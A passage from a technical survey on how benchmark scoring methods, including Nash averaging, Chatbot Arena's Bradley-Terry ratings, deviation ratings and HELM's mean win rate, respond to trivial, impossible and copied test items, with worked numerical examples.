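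### A case with two agents

A smaller example shows how the method treats each kind of padding. Agent X scores 1 on game one and 0 on game two, and agent Y does the reverse. If the second player puts a weight w on game one, X scores w and Y scores 1 − w. The first player will choose the agent with the higher score, so the second player keeps that score lowest by setting w = 1/2. Both agents then score 1/2.

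If the pool has ten copies of game one and one copy of game two, X's uniform average is 10/11 and Y's is 1/11. The Nash equilibrium still puts half the total weight on game one, spread over its ten copies, so X and Y remain tied at 1/2.

| Pool | Uniform averages of X and Y | Where the Nash weight goes | Nash averages of X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game one and game two | 1/2, 1/2 | Half on each game | 1/2, 1/2 |
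| Ten copies of game one, and game two | 10/11, 1/11 | 1/20 on each copy, half on game two | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Games one and two, and a game both win | 2/3, 2/3 | None on the new game | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Games one and two, and a game both fail | 1/3, 1/3 | All on the new game | 0, 0 |

A trivial game gets no weight, because any weight on it would only raise the first player's payoff. Every agent scores zero on an impossible game, so the second player puts all the weight on it and all agents tie, even if one agent wins every other game and its rival wins none. One such game can therefore erase any ranking, whereas in a plain average it would only shrink the gaps slightly.

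This qualifies the claim by Balduzzi and colleagues that, apart from the extra computation, including more tasks does no harm. Their appendix covers a related case, in which every score is an agent's skill minus a game's difficulty. The equilibrium then puts all its weight on the hardest game or games. This is harmless under their assumption, because a better agent leads by the same margin on every game. On an impossible pass/fail item, however, every agent gets the minimum score, so the better agent has no lead.

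The result for trivial games also depends on how the scores are scaled. For Atari, Balduzzi and colleagues first subtract the lowest score on each game from every agent's score. If all the agents have the same score, they all end up with zero, so a game that everyone won looks like one that everyone failed. Including a random player usually prevents this because it provides a low score for comparison.

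A bigger limitation shows in the earlier example, where model A alone passes 30 items and model B alone passes 10. The ten items that neither model passes would get all the weight, so suppose the tester removes them. Nash averaging then gives half the weight to the 30 items that only A passes and half to the 10 that only B passes, so the models tie, even though McNemar's test gave strong evidence that A is better. The 30 different questions count as copies of one because, with only two models and pass/fail results, their columns are identical.

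Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot detect differences between tasks that do not affect how the agents perform. They expect it to work best with a diverse set of agents and tasks. More agents, or scores finer than pass and fail, would make it less likely that two different questions have identical columns.

### Humans tie for first place

Balduzzi and colleagues tested the method on published results for 20 agents, counting the human reference and random play, on 54 Atari games. They rescaled each game's scores so that the lowest was 0 and the highest was 1.

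On the plain average, the human came eighth with 0.470, while the best algorithm scored 0.755. Under Nash averaging, the human tied for first with four algorithms at 0.354. The method gave weight to only five games: Double Dunk (32%), Centipede (29%), Private Eye (22%), Asterix (13%) and Montezuma's Revenge (about 5%). Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the collection favours games that suit current algorithms, and that agents had not yet surpassed humans.

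The first conclusion is convincing, but the tie is weaker evidence for the second than it may seem. In any such equilibrium, every agent with positive weight ties for first place. A human can be among them by doing well enough at the games where the algorithms struggle, even without being good at most games. The calculation also used a standard solver that finds an equilibrium but not necessarily the most even one, so the exact weights could differ under the full method.

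A stronger test of superhuman play is whether an agent beats the human on every game. Adding copies or trivial games can't change the result. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, reported the first agent to pass this test on the standard set of 57 games. Two earlier agents with very high average scores, MuZero and R2D2, had beaten the human on 51 and 52 games respectively, but often failed to learn at all on the others.

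An agent that beats the human on every game ranks higher under any choice of weights, including Nash weights. Agent57 did this against the usual human reference, but that does not settle how it compares with human world records, which are much higher. Requiring an agent to win every game also has the same weakness as Nash averaging, since one impossible game would make every agent fail.

### Few games and sudden jumps

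Lanctot and colleagues, also mostly at DeepMind, later tested Nash averaging on eight agents and 54 games. Without rescaling, the method put all its weight on Skiing because that game's scores are large negative numbers. With rescaling, four agents tied for first. Assault, Boxing, Breakout and Venture had all the weight, so the other 50 games did not affect the scores.

Lanctot and colleagues then added the human and a random player. The weight moved to Asterix, Breakout, Gopher and Montezuma's Revenge, and only Breakout had been in the first selection. The human joined the tie, and one algorithm dropped out of it. Rescaling may explain part of this change, since a new lowest or highest score in a game changes that game's scale for every agent. Nash averaging removes the effect of copied games but makes every score depend on which other agents the tester includes. When Lanctot and colleagues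 applied it to 25 language models in eight environments, only two environments had any weight, and GPT-4 tied with the older GPT-3.5-turbo even though GPT-4 was best in most of the eight.

One defence is that a demanding test should concentrate on weaknesses. If an agent is supposed to be generally competent, its failures on four hard games may matter more than its success on fifty easy ones. But a score based on four games is also more exposed to noise or faults in any one of them. Game-theoretic methods can also spread the weight more widely. When Lanctot and colleagues applied α-Rank, another such method, to the eight agents, it gave every game a weight between 0.5% and 5.7%. It ranked Rainbow first, as did all nine voting rules they tested.

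A small change in the data can also make the equilibrium jump, as Balduzzi and colleagues point out, although they proved that the old equilibrium stays nearly optimal. In their example, three agents start in a rock-paper-scissors cycle, and a growing advantage ε gradually breaks it. As long as ε is at most 1/2, all three have a Nash average of zero. Just above 1/2, all the weight moves to the first agent, and the second agent's score drops from 0 to about −1.5, which corresponds to an 18% chance of beating the first. Near that point, a tiny measurement error could change the result from a three-way tie to a clear loser.

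Near-copies of games can cause similar jumps in the weights. Suppose the tester adds a variant of game one on which X scores 0.9 instead of 1 and Y still scores 0. If the variant were an exact copy, each version would have a weight of 1/4. Because it is slightly harder for X, the variant has a weight of 0.53 and the original has none. The agents' scores barely change, from 0.50 to 0.47, but a tester who uses the weights to judge which games matter would draw the wrong conclusion.

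In *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) call protection that covers only exact copies "very brittle", because it guarantees nothing once a copy contains a little noise. They propose weights based on the distance between tasks. Tasks that are close together share some of their weight, small changes in a task change its weight only slightly, and every task keeps some influence. But the designer has to choose the distance measure, which determines what counts as a copy.

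The choice of distance also determines how much trivial items affect the scores. If distance reflects how agents perform, all trivial items are at the same point, so adding hundreds more after the first should have little effect. If distance reflects the content of the tasks, trivial items on different subjects are far apart, so each gets its own share of the weight. Padding then narrows the gaps between agents much as it does in a plain average.

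### When a copy should count

Lanctot and colleagues reject the goal of keeping results unchanged when tasks are copied. They argue that if copies never matter, a tester has no way to give an important task more weight. They prefer to treat each task as a voter that ranks the agents, so a task included twice gets two votes. Balduzzi and colleagues partly concede this point, acknowledging that Nash averaging takes control away from the user, who may have good reasons to disagree with its weights.

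The objection is strong when a test repeats tasks because they are common in real use. If a delivery robot makes nine trips on pavements for every trip across a field, a test of its reliability should have the same proportions, but Nash averaging could give most of the weight to the field. The resulting score would be useful for finding weaknesses but wouldn't predict everyday reliability.

However, a tester can express importance without copies by averaging by group, as with MMLU's subjects, and giving each group an explicit weight. Adding another pavement task would then leave the total weight of pavement driving at 90%. Readers could also see and dispute that figure, whereas a weight that comes from the number of copies is easy to miss and may be an accident of how someone collected the tasks. Neither version of Nash averaging described here, for agents on tasks or agents against each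 other, lets the tester set such weights.

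## Chatbot Arena: Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings

Visitors to Chatbot Arena enter their own prompts and vote between answers from two anonymous models. The site launched in 2023 within the research group LMSYS, later became a company called LMArena, and is now called Arena. Its ratings are peer-relative, meaning they are based entirely on how models do against each other.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena write the prompts, so the item pool contains greetings, jokes, easy questions and many repeats. The table of results is also unusually sparse. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a set of 128,287 released votes, two different pairs of models almost never get the same prompt. A tester therefore can't tell whether a prompt is trivial for all models, only whether two of them tied on it. How the ratings react to trivial or duplicate prompts depends mainly on how the scoring method treats those ties.

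### From votes to ratings

The Elo system comes from chess. If models A and B have ratings R(A) and R(B), the expected result for A is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400)).

Equal ratings give 0.5, and a lead of 191 points gives 0.75. After each vote, A's rating changes to

R(A) + K(y − E),

where y is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 1/2 for a tie, and K sets the size of the steps. B's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. With K = 10 and a lead of 191 points, A gains 2.5 points for a win and loses 7.5 for a defeat. A tie also costs A 2.5 points, because a model that far ahead was expected to do better.

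This update gives recent votes more weight than old ones, which is a weakness when the models being measured don't change. A model that is 70 points ahead and then ties 100 times ends up only about 4 points ahead, however many votes it had won before. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) point out in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that such running scores do not settle at the models' true strengths, even when true strengths exist, while a fit to all the votes at once does.

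The Arena uses such a fit, the Bradley-Terry model. It has the same formula for the chance of winning, but it looks for the set of ratings that makes the whole record of votes most likely. For two models with W wins for A and L wins for B, the logarithm of that likelihood is W ln p + L ln(1 − p), where p is A's chance of winning. It peaks where W/p = L/(1 − p), so p is simply A's share of the wins, and

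A's lead = 400 × log10(W / L).

With more than two models, Bradley-Terry fits the ratings to all the pairs at once, so that each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number. LMArena has published Arena-Rank, the program behind its leaderboards, which implements Bradley-Terry and an extension that corrects for answer style.

Only differences between Arena ratings are meaningful, so absolute scores require fixing one model's rating. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* fixes Mixtral-8x7B at 1114. If padding shrinks all the gaps between ratings, models above Mixtral lose points and models below it gain points.

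### Ties as half-wins

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that roughly 30–40% of votes were ties in each of three sets of Arena votes. They describe the Arena as counting a tie as both a win and a loss for each model, which amounts to half a win each. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), which covers method changes since July 2025, lists no change to this rule up to October 26, 2026.

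The ranking package Scorio converts a pass/fail table into paired results, counting a tie when two models both pass or both fail an item. In the earlier example with 100 items, A wins 30 comparisons, B wins 10 and 60 are ties. With ties as half-wins, A has 30 + 30 = 60 wins and B has 10 + 30 = 40, so A leads by 400 × log10(60/40) = 70 points. Adding 100 trivial items, which both models pass, gives each another 50 wins. The count becomes 110 to 90, and the lead falls to 35 points. As the number of ties grows, the lead approaches zero. Impossible items have the same effect because Scorio also counts a tie when both models fail.

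The evidence that A is ahead barely changes, though. With an ordinary 95% interval that accounts for ties, A's lead is about 70 ± 43 points before the padding and 35 ± 21 after it. Both pools support the conclusion that A is ahead, but a reader who takes the size of the lead as a measure of how much better A is would think half the advantage had disappeared.

With more than two models, counting a tie as half a win can even let trivial prompts reverse the ranking. Suppose that A and B never meet. A beats a weak model D in 95 of 100 votes, B beats C in 80 of 100, and C beats D in 80 of 100. A is then 512 points above D. B is 241 points above C, which is 241 above D, so B is 482 above D and ranks below A. If each of these three pairs also ties on 100 trivial prompts, A's lead over D drops to 168 points. The two smaller gaps shrink less and still add up to 215, so B now ranks above A. The Arena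 compares most models through many different opponents, which should make such reversals much rarer than in this chain, but they are still possible under the half-win rule.

### Dropping ties, or modelling them

If the tester drops ties, A has 30 wins and B has 10 both before and after the padding, so A's lead stays at 400 × log10(3) = 191 points. The same holds for any number of models, because a prompt on which they all tie is left out of the calculation. McNemar's test likewise uses only the discordant items.

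Dropping ties throws away information about how often the models differ. Two older statistical models keep the ties and give them a probability of their own. Let r be A's strength divided by B's, so that the lead is 400 × log10(r). In Davidson's model, the chances of a win for A, a win for B and a tie are in the proportions

r : 1 : ν√r,

where ν measures how common ties are. The ratio of A's wins to B's is r whatever the value of ν. With two models, the fit can match all three frequencies exactly, so r is 30/10 = 3 in both pools. The 100 new ties only raise ν, from 3.5 to 9.2.

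Rao and Kupper's model assumes that voters call a tie when the difference they perceive is below some threshold. A's chance of winning is r/(r + θ) and B's is 1/(1 + θr), where r is the ratio of A's strength to B's, and θ is 1 if there are no ties and grows with the threshold. In the original pool, A wins with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.1. The first equation gives r/θ = 3/7 and the second gives θr = 9. Multiplying them gives r² = 27/7, so r is 1.96 and A's lead is 117 points. In the padded pool, the probabilities are 0.15 and 0.05, so r² = (3/17) × 19 and the lead is 105 points. As more ties are added, the lead approaches 95 points, half of the 191 that the same 3:1 ratio of wins gives without ties.

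| Treatment of ties | A's lead with 60 ties | With 160 ties | With unlimited ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-wins | 70 | 35 | 0 |
| Dropped | 191 | 191 | 191 |
| Davidson | 191 | 191 | 191 |
| Rao-Kupper | 117 | 105 | 95 |

Davidson's model loses its advantage when it covers many chatbots with a single ν. It then assumes that evenly matched chatbots tie more often than unequal ones, so many ties between two chatbots count as evidence that they are close in strength. But trivial prompts can produce ties between any two chatbots.

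Real votes don't fit that assumption well. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) reports errors above 10% on tie outcomes when it applies both models to Arena data. It proposes a more flexible model that lets the tendency to tie vary between pairs of chatbots, which cuts the errors in fitting ties by two orders of magnitude. However, a pair could still tie often either because the chatbots are similar or because people asked them easy questions, and the model can't distinguish the two.

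To test these explanations, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the difficulty of 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on prompts with difficulty 0, and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective prompts, which often have one correct answer. The gap between two models' ratings hardly mattered. Ties were rarer only among the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps, and only by 4% to 11%.

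They also replayed the votes in order and predicted each result from the ratings at that point. For Elo, Bradley-Terry and two other rating systems, they compared the usual updates with updates that skipped ties. Skipping ties improved the predictions in 11 of 12 combinations of system and dataset, even though the results to be predicted still included ties. Omitting the same number of votes at random had no such effect. The gains were small. For Bradley-Terry ratings on search questions, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. But if ties were strong evidence that two models are equally good, ignoring them should have made the predictions worse.

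This supports dropping ties when the aim is to estimate which model is stronger. The half-win rating is reasonable for estimating how much the choice of model matters to a typical visitor. If A and B give equally good answers to 60% of prompts, a visitor who switches from B to A will often notice no difference, and a 191-point lead would overstate the improvement that visitor experiences.

Since May 2026, the Arena's ratings have also included votes from battles that start inside an ordinary chat with one model. The Arena excludes battles in which the visitor skips the vote, so every remaining vote picks a winner. Suppose visitors skip whenever they would have declared a tie. Another 100 comparisons between A and B would then add 30 wins for A, 10 for B and no ties. The combined count would be 90 to 50, and A's lead would grow from 70 to 102 points although neither model had changed. If visitors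 instead pick a side at random when the answers seem equal, the lead stays near 70. The Arena corrects these votes for bias towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the one in the earlier chat, but neither correction deals with the missing ties.

### How the Arena handles repeated prompts

Chatbot Arena introduced its first rule against repeated prompts in May 2024. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) explains that many first-time visitors type a greeting such as "hello". LMSYS capped the most common 0.1% of prompts at 25 occurrences each. These were about 1,000 prompts, mostly greetings in various languages, and the cap removed 8.6% of the votes.

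In July 2025, the Arena extended the limit to the most frequent 0.5% of prompts, which removes around 10% of the votes. The rule uses hashing, which gives each text a short code. Identical texts get the same code, but changing a word normally changes the code, so the rule should catch exact copies and miss rewordings. In January 2026, the Arena also began removing duplicates from its image and video generation leaderboards.

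Repeated or reworded prompts make up a substantial part of the pool. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* measured how similar each prompt was to earlier ones and found that 70–80% were fresh. Variants of "hi" alone made up 2.1% of the data. Other repeats came from standard questions people use to try out models, and from visitors who sent the same prompt several times in a row.

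Removing greetings probably stops a few prompts from counting thousands of times and also removes ties, because most models can answer "hello" about equally well. When ties count as half-wins, removing them spreads the ratings out, just as removing trivial items from an exam widens the gaps in percent correct.

The Arena also makes a separate adjustment, giving less weight to battles that involve models that appear often. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) states that this keeps scores unbiased however the site picks the pairs. The adjustment guards against an uneven choice of models but doesn't help with an uneven choice of prompts.

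The Arena also publishes separate leaderboards by category. The "Hard" category includes about a third of all prompts. The "Expert" category, added in November 2025, includes only the 5.5% that show the most depth of reasoning and specificity, and Arena reports that it separates models more sharply. Eight occupational categories cover fields such as law, medicine and software. These filters remove many near-trivial prompts from the category scores, but the overall score still depends on the full mix.

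### An attack with copied prompts

Copies of prompts that have a winner can still shift a rating, whether ties are dropped or modelled. Suppose A wins 30 prompts and B wins ten. If a tester adds three copies of each prompt that B wins, B has 40 wins to A's 30 and leads by 50 points with ties dropped. Anyone can add such copies on an open website by typing them in.

Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, simulated this kind of attack. They used 17 models and the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, a fixed test made from Arena prompts that separate leading models well. Gemini 1.5 Pro, acting as judge, made 544,000 judgments. It compared the answers of every pair of models to every prompt eight times, four times in each order to balance out any preference for the first or second answer.

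The target was the top-ranked model, which was also Gemini 1.5 Pro. For each prompt, Liu and colleagues computed Gemini's average result against the other models, on a scale from −1 to 1. They then added copies of prompts, strongly favoring those where Gemini had done badly. If its average was half a point lower on one prompt than on another, the first was about 150 times as likely to be copied.

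With 250 copies in the pool, a third of all prompts, the model had fallen well down the Elo ranking, although none of the 17 models had changed any answers. Under the alternative rating that Liu and colleagues proposed, the model still ranked first with 500 copies.

The judge may have favoured its own answers, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, so the experiment is poor evidence that Gemini 1.5 Pro was the best of these models. That possible bias matters less for the main finding, because both rating methods used the same judgments and the copies disturbed only one method.

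### The game with a king and a rebel

The alternative rating comes from an imaginary game. Nash averaging, described earlier for Atari, uses a contest between agents and tasks, and the task player looks for tasks on which agents do badly. The Arena compares two models on a prompt, so Liu and colleagues use three players:

- The king picks a model and earns between −1 and 1, depending on how clearly its answer beats the rebel's.
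- The rebel also picks a model and earns the opposite amount. If it picks the same model as the king, it gets −1, so it has to look for the best challenger among the others.
- The prompt player picks a prompt and earns the size of the difference between the two answers, no matter who wins.

If two models tie on a prompt, the prompt player's payoff is zero. In an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own choice. The prompt player therefore puts no weight on a prompt that never separates the models in play, as long as another prompt does. This applies to both trivial and impossible prompts. In Nash averaging, by contrast, a single impossible task can take all the weight and make every agent tie.

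A model's rating is how much the king's payoff would change if the king switched to that model while the other two players kept their equilibrium strategies. The highest possible rating is zero, because no player can gain by switching alone from an equilibrium.

This game has many equilibria, and they give different ratings. Liu and colleagues found 80 in which each player makes a single fixed choice. In some of these, the king picks the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash and the whole rating depends on one request for a Python function. The method therefore needs a rule for choosing an equilibrium, and adding copies must not change the rule's result.

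Theirs starts from a state in which each player spreads its choices widely. The players then shift gradually towards the choices that pay more, until they are close to an equilibrium. The starting point matters. If a player has two options, A and B, and someone adds eight copies of B, an even spread over all ten puts 90% of the weight on B. Liu and colleagues therefore replace the usual measure of spread with one that they call affinity entropy. For exact copies, and with the settings in their experiments, it equals

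1 − (the sum of the squared total weights of each group of copies).

This measure is largest when A gets half the weight and the nine versions of B share the other half, as if there were no copies. When the procedure used the standard measure instead, copies could change the ratings.

Before the attack, the new ranking was close to the Elo ranking, with a few models moving by one or two places. But it depends on far fewer prompts. Liu and colleagues note that a small subset of prompts that separthe leading models heavily influences the ratings. A faulty judgment on one of these prompts could do more harm than it would in a plain average.

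The guarantee also covers only exact copies. To test near-copies, Liu and colleagues added random noise of up to 0.01 to the payoffs of the copied prompts. Even with 1,000 near-copies, the equilibrium ranking changed gradually, while the Elo ranking again became badly skewed. This is encouraging, but the test was not hard, since rewording a real prompt can change the winner and move a payoff by a whole point. It remains open whether such a prompt would count as a near-copy under the method, and whether it should.

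### What developers would optimise

Repeated prompts may also influence which models companies build. Liu and colleagues explored this with a simulation in which each model has a level of ability in several skills and each prompt requires a mix of them. In each round, a developer adds an improved model that takes first place.

When the model with the highest Elo rating took first place, the models became increasingly specialised in the skills that the first prompts happened to over-represent. If the average prompt is 50% coding, 30% mathematics and 20% writing, a given improvement in coding raises a model's average result two and a half times as much as the same improvement in writing, so a developer who wants the top rating will work on coding and will keep doing so in the next round.

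Liu and colleagues also added new prompts to the pool, choosing the one out of 64 candidates that best separated the existing models. This made the specialisation worse, because by then the models differed most in the over-represented skill. Selecting prompts this way is a common remedy for trivial items, but in this simulation it increased redundancy. When developers and prompt writers aimed for high equilibrium ratings instead, the models improved in different skills over time.

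The simulation leaves out much of real model development. It assumes that skills are independent and equally easy to improve, whereas training a model on code might also make it better at mathematics. It does show the direction of the incentive. *The Leaderboard Illusion* makes a related argument about the real Arena, that companies with more access to its data can tune their models to its mix of prompts.

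### Deviation ratings

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers at Google DeepMind, avoids choosing among equilibria. It uses a broader kind of equilibrium, the coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator draws a combination of choices for all the players from a known distribution. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player expects to gain by ignoring the mediator and always making the same choice.

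The expected change in payoff from such a switch is a deviation gain. In any equilibrium, all deviation gains are zero or negative. The method works out ratings as follows:

1. It finds the distribution that makes the largest deviation gain, over all players and choices, as small as possible.
2. It fixes the gains that can't go any lower. These become the ratings of the corresponding models or prompts.
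3. It repeats the first step for the choices that don't have a rating yet, until all of them do.

Several distributions can produce the same result, but the deviation gains are unique, so there is no need to choose between the distributions. Each step is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve efficiently.

Copies have no effect because each model or prompt adds the condition that switching to it must not raise the player's payoff, and a clone only repeats an existing condition. Marris and colleagues prove that the ratings also stay the same if someone adds a mixture of existing choices, or if a player's payoffs rise by an amount that depends only on the other players' choices. A model that does at least as well as another in every situation never gets a lower rating. These proofs don't cover trivial items in general. The first trivial task is a new choice rather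 than a copy, so the proofs don't guarantee that every rating stays exactly the same, even though the task player gains nothing from it. A second trivial task is a clone of the first and has no further effect.

Marris and colleagues could not test their method on the Arena's votes because the method requires results for every model on every prompt. They instead used LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks, and built a three-player game from its scores. One player picks a task and the other two each pick a model. Each model player earns its model's score on the task minus the other model's score, and the task player earns the absolute value of that difference.

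In this game, the opponent's score cancels out of the deviation gain, so a model's rating is its average score over the tasks, weighted by the equilibrium, minus a constant. This is similar in form to percent correct, but it gives more weight to tasks that separate the strongest models.

On data from August 2024, plain averages and Elo gave almost identical ratings. Under the deviation ratings, four models tied for first place: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. Each had its own strength, such as generating code for Claude, summarising for Gemini and the word puzzle Connections for GPT-4o.

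Marris and colleagues think this matches how people read such results: if no model is best at everything, ranking the leaders requires a further assumption about which tasks matter. That is fair, but it limits what the rating is good for. A company that mostly needs summaries already knows which task matters to it, and a four-way tie hides which model summarizes best. The tie also gives little information about how far apart the four models are on the tasks that get no weight.

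### Do frequent prompts deserve more weight?

One defense of the Arena's approach is that repeated prompts show what people often use chatbots for. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that presented the platform, describes its prompts as "accurately reflecting real-world LLM applications". LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* describes the company's mission as evaluation "grounded in real-world uses". If all requests for help with emails counted as one, the rating would not reflect how many people benefit from a model that writes better emails.

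The defence works for requests that different people make because they need the answer, but not for much of the repetition that the Arena has found. Greetings from first-time visitors, stock questions for trying out models and the same prompt sent five times in a row show how people behave on a comparison site. The Arena already limits the most frequent prompts, so it accepts that frequency and importance can differ. But its rule is based only on the number of occurrences, so it could also discard votes on a question that thousands of people need answered.

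Marris and colleagues argue that people who submit prompts to the Arena may not represent language model users in general. A recent change at the Arena supports this concern. When it began to count battles from ordinary chats, Arena reported that the new prompts were longer, harder and more often about coding. This shifted the mix of prompts, even though both sets came from real visitors to the same website.

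Deliberate copies are the clearest case against counting every repeat. The Arena limits frequent prompts and, since September 2025, has filtered users whose voting patterns are statistically abnormal. An attacker who spreads reworded prompts over many accounts might get past both safeguards. Explicit weights for each prompt category, like the group weights suggested for the robot's trips, would be safer if they came from an independent sample of what people ask for.

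## HELM: average win rates and rankings

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a set of benchmarks that Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models first released in November 2022, counted wins on whole tasks, whereas the Arena counts wins on single prompts. In *HELM Lite*, Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) considered it dubious to average scores from tasks with different metrics, such as exact match for some answers and a word-overlap score for translations. They instead reported the mean win rate, which is the share of the other models that a model beats on a task, averaged over the tasks.

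### Wins instead of points

With m models and n tasks, a model's mean win rate is

(number of models it beats, summed over all tasks) / (n × (m − 1)).

Mean win rate is equivalent to the Borda count, an election method that Jean-Charles de Borda published in 1781. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets a point for every rival placed below it. If the n tasks are the voters and the m models are the candidates, dividing a model's Borda points by n(m − 1) gives its mean win rate. The two methods therefore always produce the same ranking, as Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Arrow*.

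Adding trivial items to a task does not change a model's mean win rate. The items shrink all the gaps between models on that task by the same proportion, so the models stay in the same order. With an average of subject accuracies, trivial items in one subject can change the ranking, as the MMLU example with two subjects showed.

The cost is that the score ignores the size of a lead. Suppose that models A and B take five tasks:

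| Task | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 60 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 |
| 3 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| 4 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| 5 | 99.0 | 99.1 |

Model A has the higher mean accuracy, 91.4 to 83.5, but model B wins three tasks to two, and the win rate counts a lead of 0.1 points as much as a lead of 20.

HELM Lite uses at most 1,000 items per task, and on a task of that size one question is worth 0.1 points. B's win therefore depends on three questions out of 5,000. If two equally good models each answer 99% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, the standard error of the gap between them is about 0.4 points, so a 0.1-point lead is close to a coin toss. With three such tasks, A would lose the overall comparison one time in eight despite its large lead on both hard tasks. With nine, it would lose one time in four, and the risk approaches one half as the number of near-trivial tasks grows.

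A strictly trivial task, on which all models tie, is much less harmful. It gives every model the same credit, so it can't change their order.

| Change to the example | Mean accuracy of A and B | Mean win rate of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4, 83.5 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| Number of items in each task doubled with trivial ones | 95.7, 91.7 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| Five trivial tasks added | 95.7, 91.7 | 0.45, 0.55 |
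| Three near-trivial tasks removed | 80.0, 60.0 | 1.00, 0.00 |

The third row counts a tie as half a win. If a tie counts as no win, the rates fall to 0.20 and 0.30, but the order stays the same. The order can change if the software breaks ties. Gordienko and colleagues, whose method needs strict rankings, break ties alphabetically in their main analysis. Under that rule, a trivial task would favour models whose names come early in the alphabet. When they broke ties in reverse alphabetical order or at random instead, the overall pattern stayed the same, although the results for some combinations of models and metrics changed.

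Averages and win rates also disagree in real data. Oh (2026), in *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, compared pairs of leading models on ten public leaderboards. For each pair, Oh checked whether the model with the better mean also won more than 60% of the tasks, whether its lead was large enough relative to the variation between tasks, and whether the lead would survive removing a fifth of the tasks. More than half of the winners failed at least one check. In the example, A would pass the second and third checks but fail the first, because it won only 40% of the tasks. On HELM's version of MMLU, failures were most common among the top ten models, where the scores are closest.

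### The other models in the comparison

In 2023, Liang and colleagues acknowledged another drawback of the mean win rate, which is that it depends on which models are compared. Suppose model C joins the example, scoring 70 on each hard task and 98 on each easy one. A now beats both B and C on each hard task and beats C on each easy task, for 7 wins out of a possible 10. B beats both A and C on each easy task but neither on the hard tasks, for 6 wins. The mean win rates are 0.70 for A and 0.60 for B, so A takes the lead although neither model's answers have changed.

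Model C affects how models A and B compare only on tasks where it scores between them. This partly makes up for the fact that win rates ignore the size of a lead. In a field of 60 models, a 20-point gap usually contains several others, and each of them adds to the leader's margin. This works poorly when scores are near the maximum. If 30 models score between 98.5 and 99.5 on an easy task, a few minor errors can drop a model as many places as a serious weakness on a hard task.

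This effect can occur without near-trivial tasks. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) gives an example with nine tasks and three models, two of which tie for first place with 10 Borda points each. Adding a fourth model breaks the tie, 19 to 16, even though the original three keep their order on every task.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that changing the voting rule can't fully solve this problem. His theorem covers any method that turns several rankings of three or more candidates into one overall ranking. For benchmarks, it says that no method can do all of the following:

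- It produces a consistent overall ranking for every possible set of task rankings.
- If every task ranks A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- No single task always decides the result.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each task orders A and B. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The mean win rate fails the last condition, as the example with model C showed. A majority vote on each pair of models satisfies it, because the vote between A and B doesn't depend on any other model. But majorities can form a rock-paper-scissors cycle, so there may be no overall ranking.

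The theorem doesn't apply to mean accuracy, which uses the scores themselves, so adding C can't change which of A and B has the higher average. However, averaging requires scores on different tasks to be comparable, and it gives a task with widely spread scores more influence than one where all models score about the same.

### Diversity and stability

Arrow's theorem shows that failures are possible but not how large they are. Zhang and Hardt measured their size on seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that use win rates. Their measure of diversity is 0 if all tasks rank the models identically and about 1 if the rankings differ as much as random ones would. Their measure of sensitivity is the most they could shift the overall ranking by making changes that should not matter.

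Win rates were tested by taking the top 20% of the models and searching for the set of weaker models whose addition would most disrupt their order. In more than half of the eleven benchmarks, at least one model moved by half the length of the ranking or more. In the smaller benchmarks, that can be a move of only two places. Seven of the eleven come from a version of HELM for image generators with 26 models, so the top 20% is about five models.

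To test average scores, Zhang and Hardt replaced part of a task's answer key with random labels. All models have the same expected score on those questions, so randomising half of the labels halves the expected gaps between models on that task and keeps their order. Adding one trivial item for every original item would have the same effect. The experiment therefore also measures how much someone could change an average over tasks by adding proportionally more trivial items to some tasks than to others.

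| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of models that changed order | Largest move, as a share of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE (8 language tasks) | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE (9 language tasks) | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard (6 varied tasks) | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

These are extreme cases, in which as little as 1% of a task's labels could remain intact, equivalent to adding 99 trivial items for every original one. But even when every task on the Open LLM Leaderboard kept at least half of its labels, 13% of the pairs could change order and one of the 100 models could move about 45 places. A developer could get the same result by adding trivial items that at most double the size of each task. The search looked for the worst combination, so accidental padding would usually have less effect.

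Among benchmarks that use averages, diversity had correlations of 0.96 with the share of reordered pairs and 0.77 with the largest move. For win rates, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50. Zhang and Hardt also plotted two artificial extremes, one task copied 100 times and 100 tasks with random scores. Including these may make the relationship look stronger than it is among real benchmarks. GLUE does not fit a simple trade-off, because its tasks mostly agree but one model could still move by 72% of the ranking.

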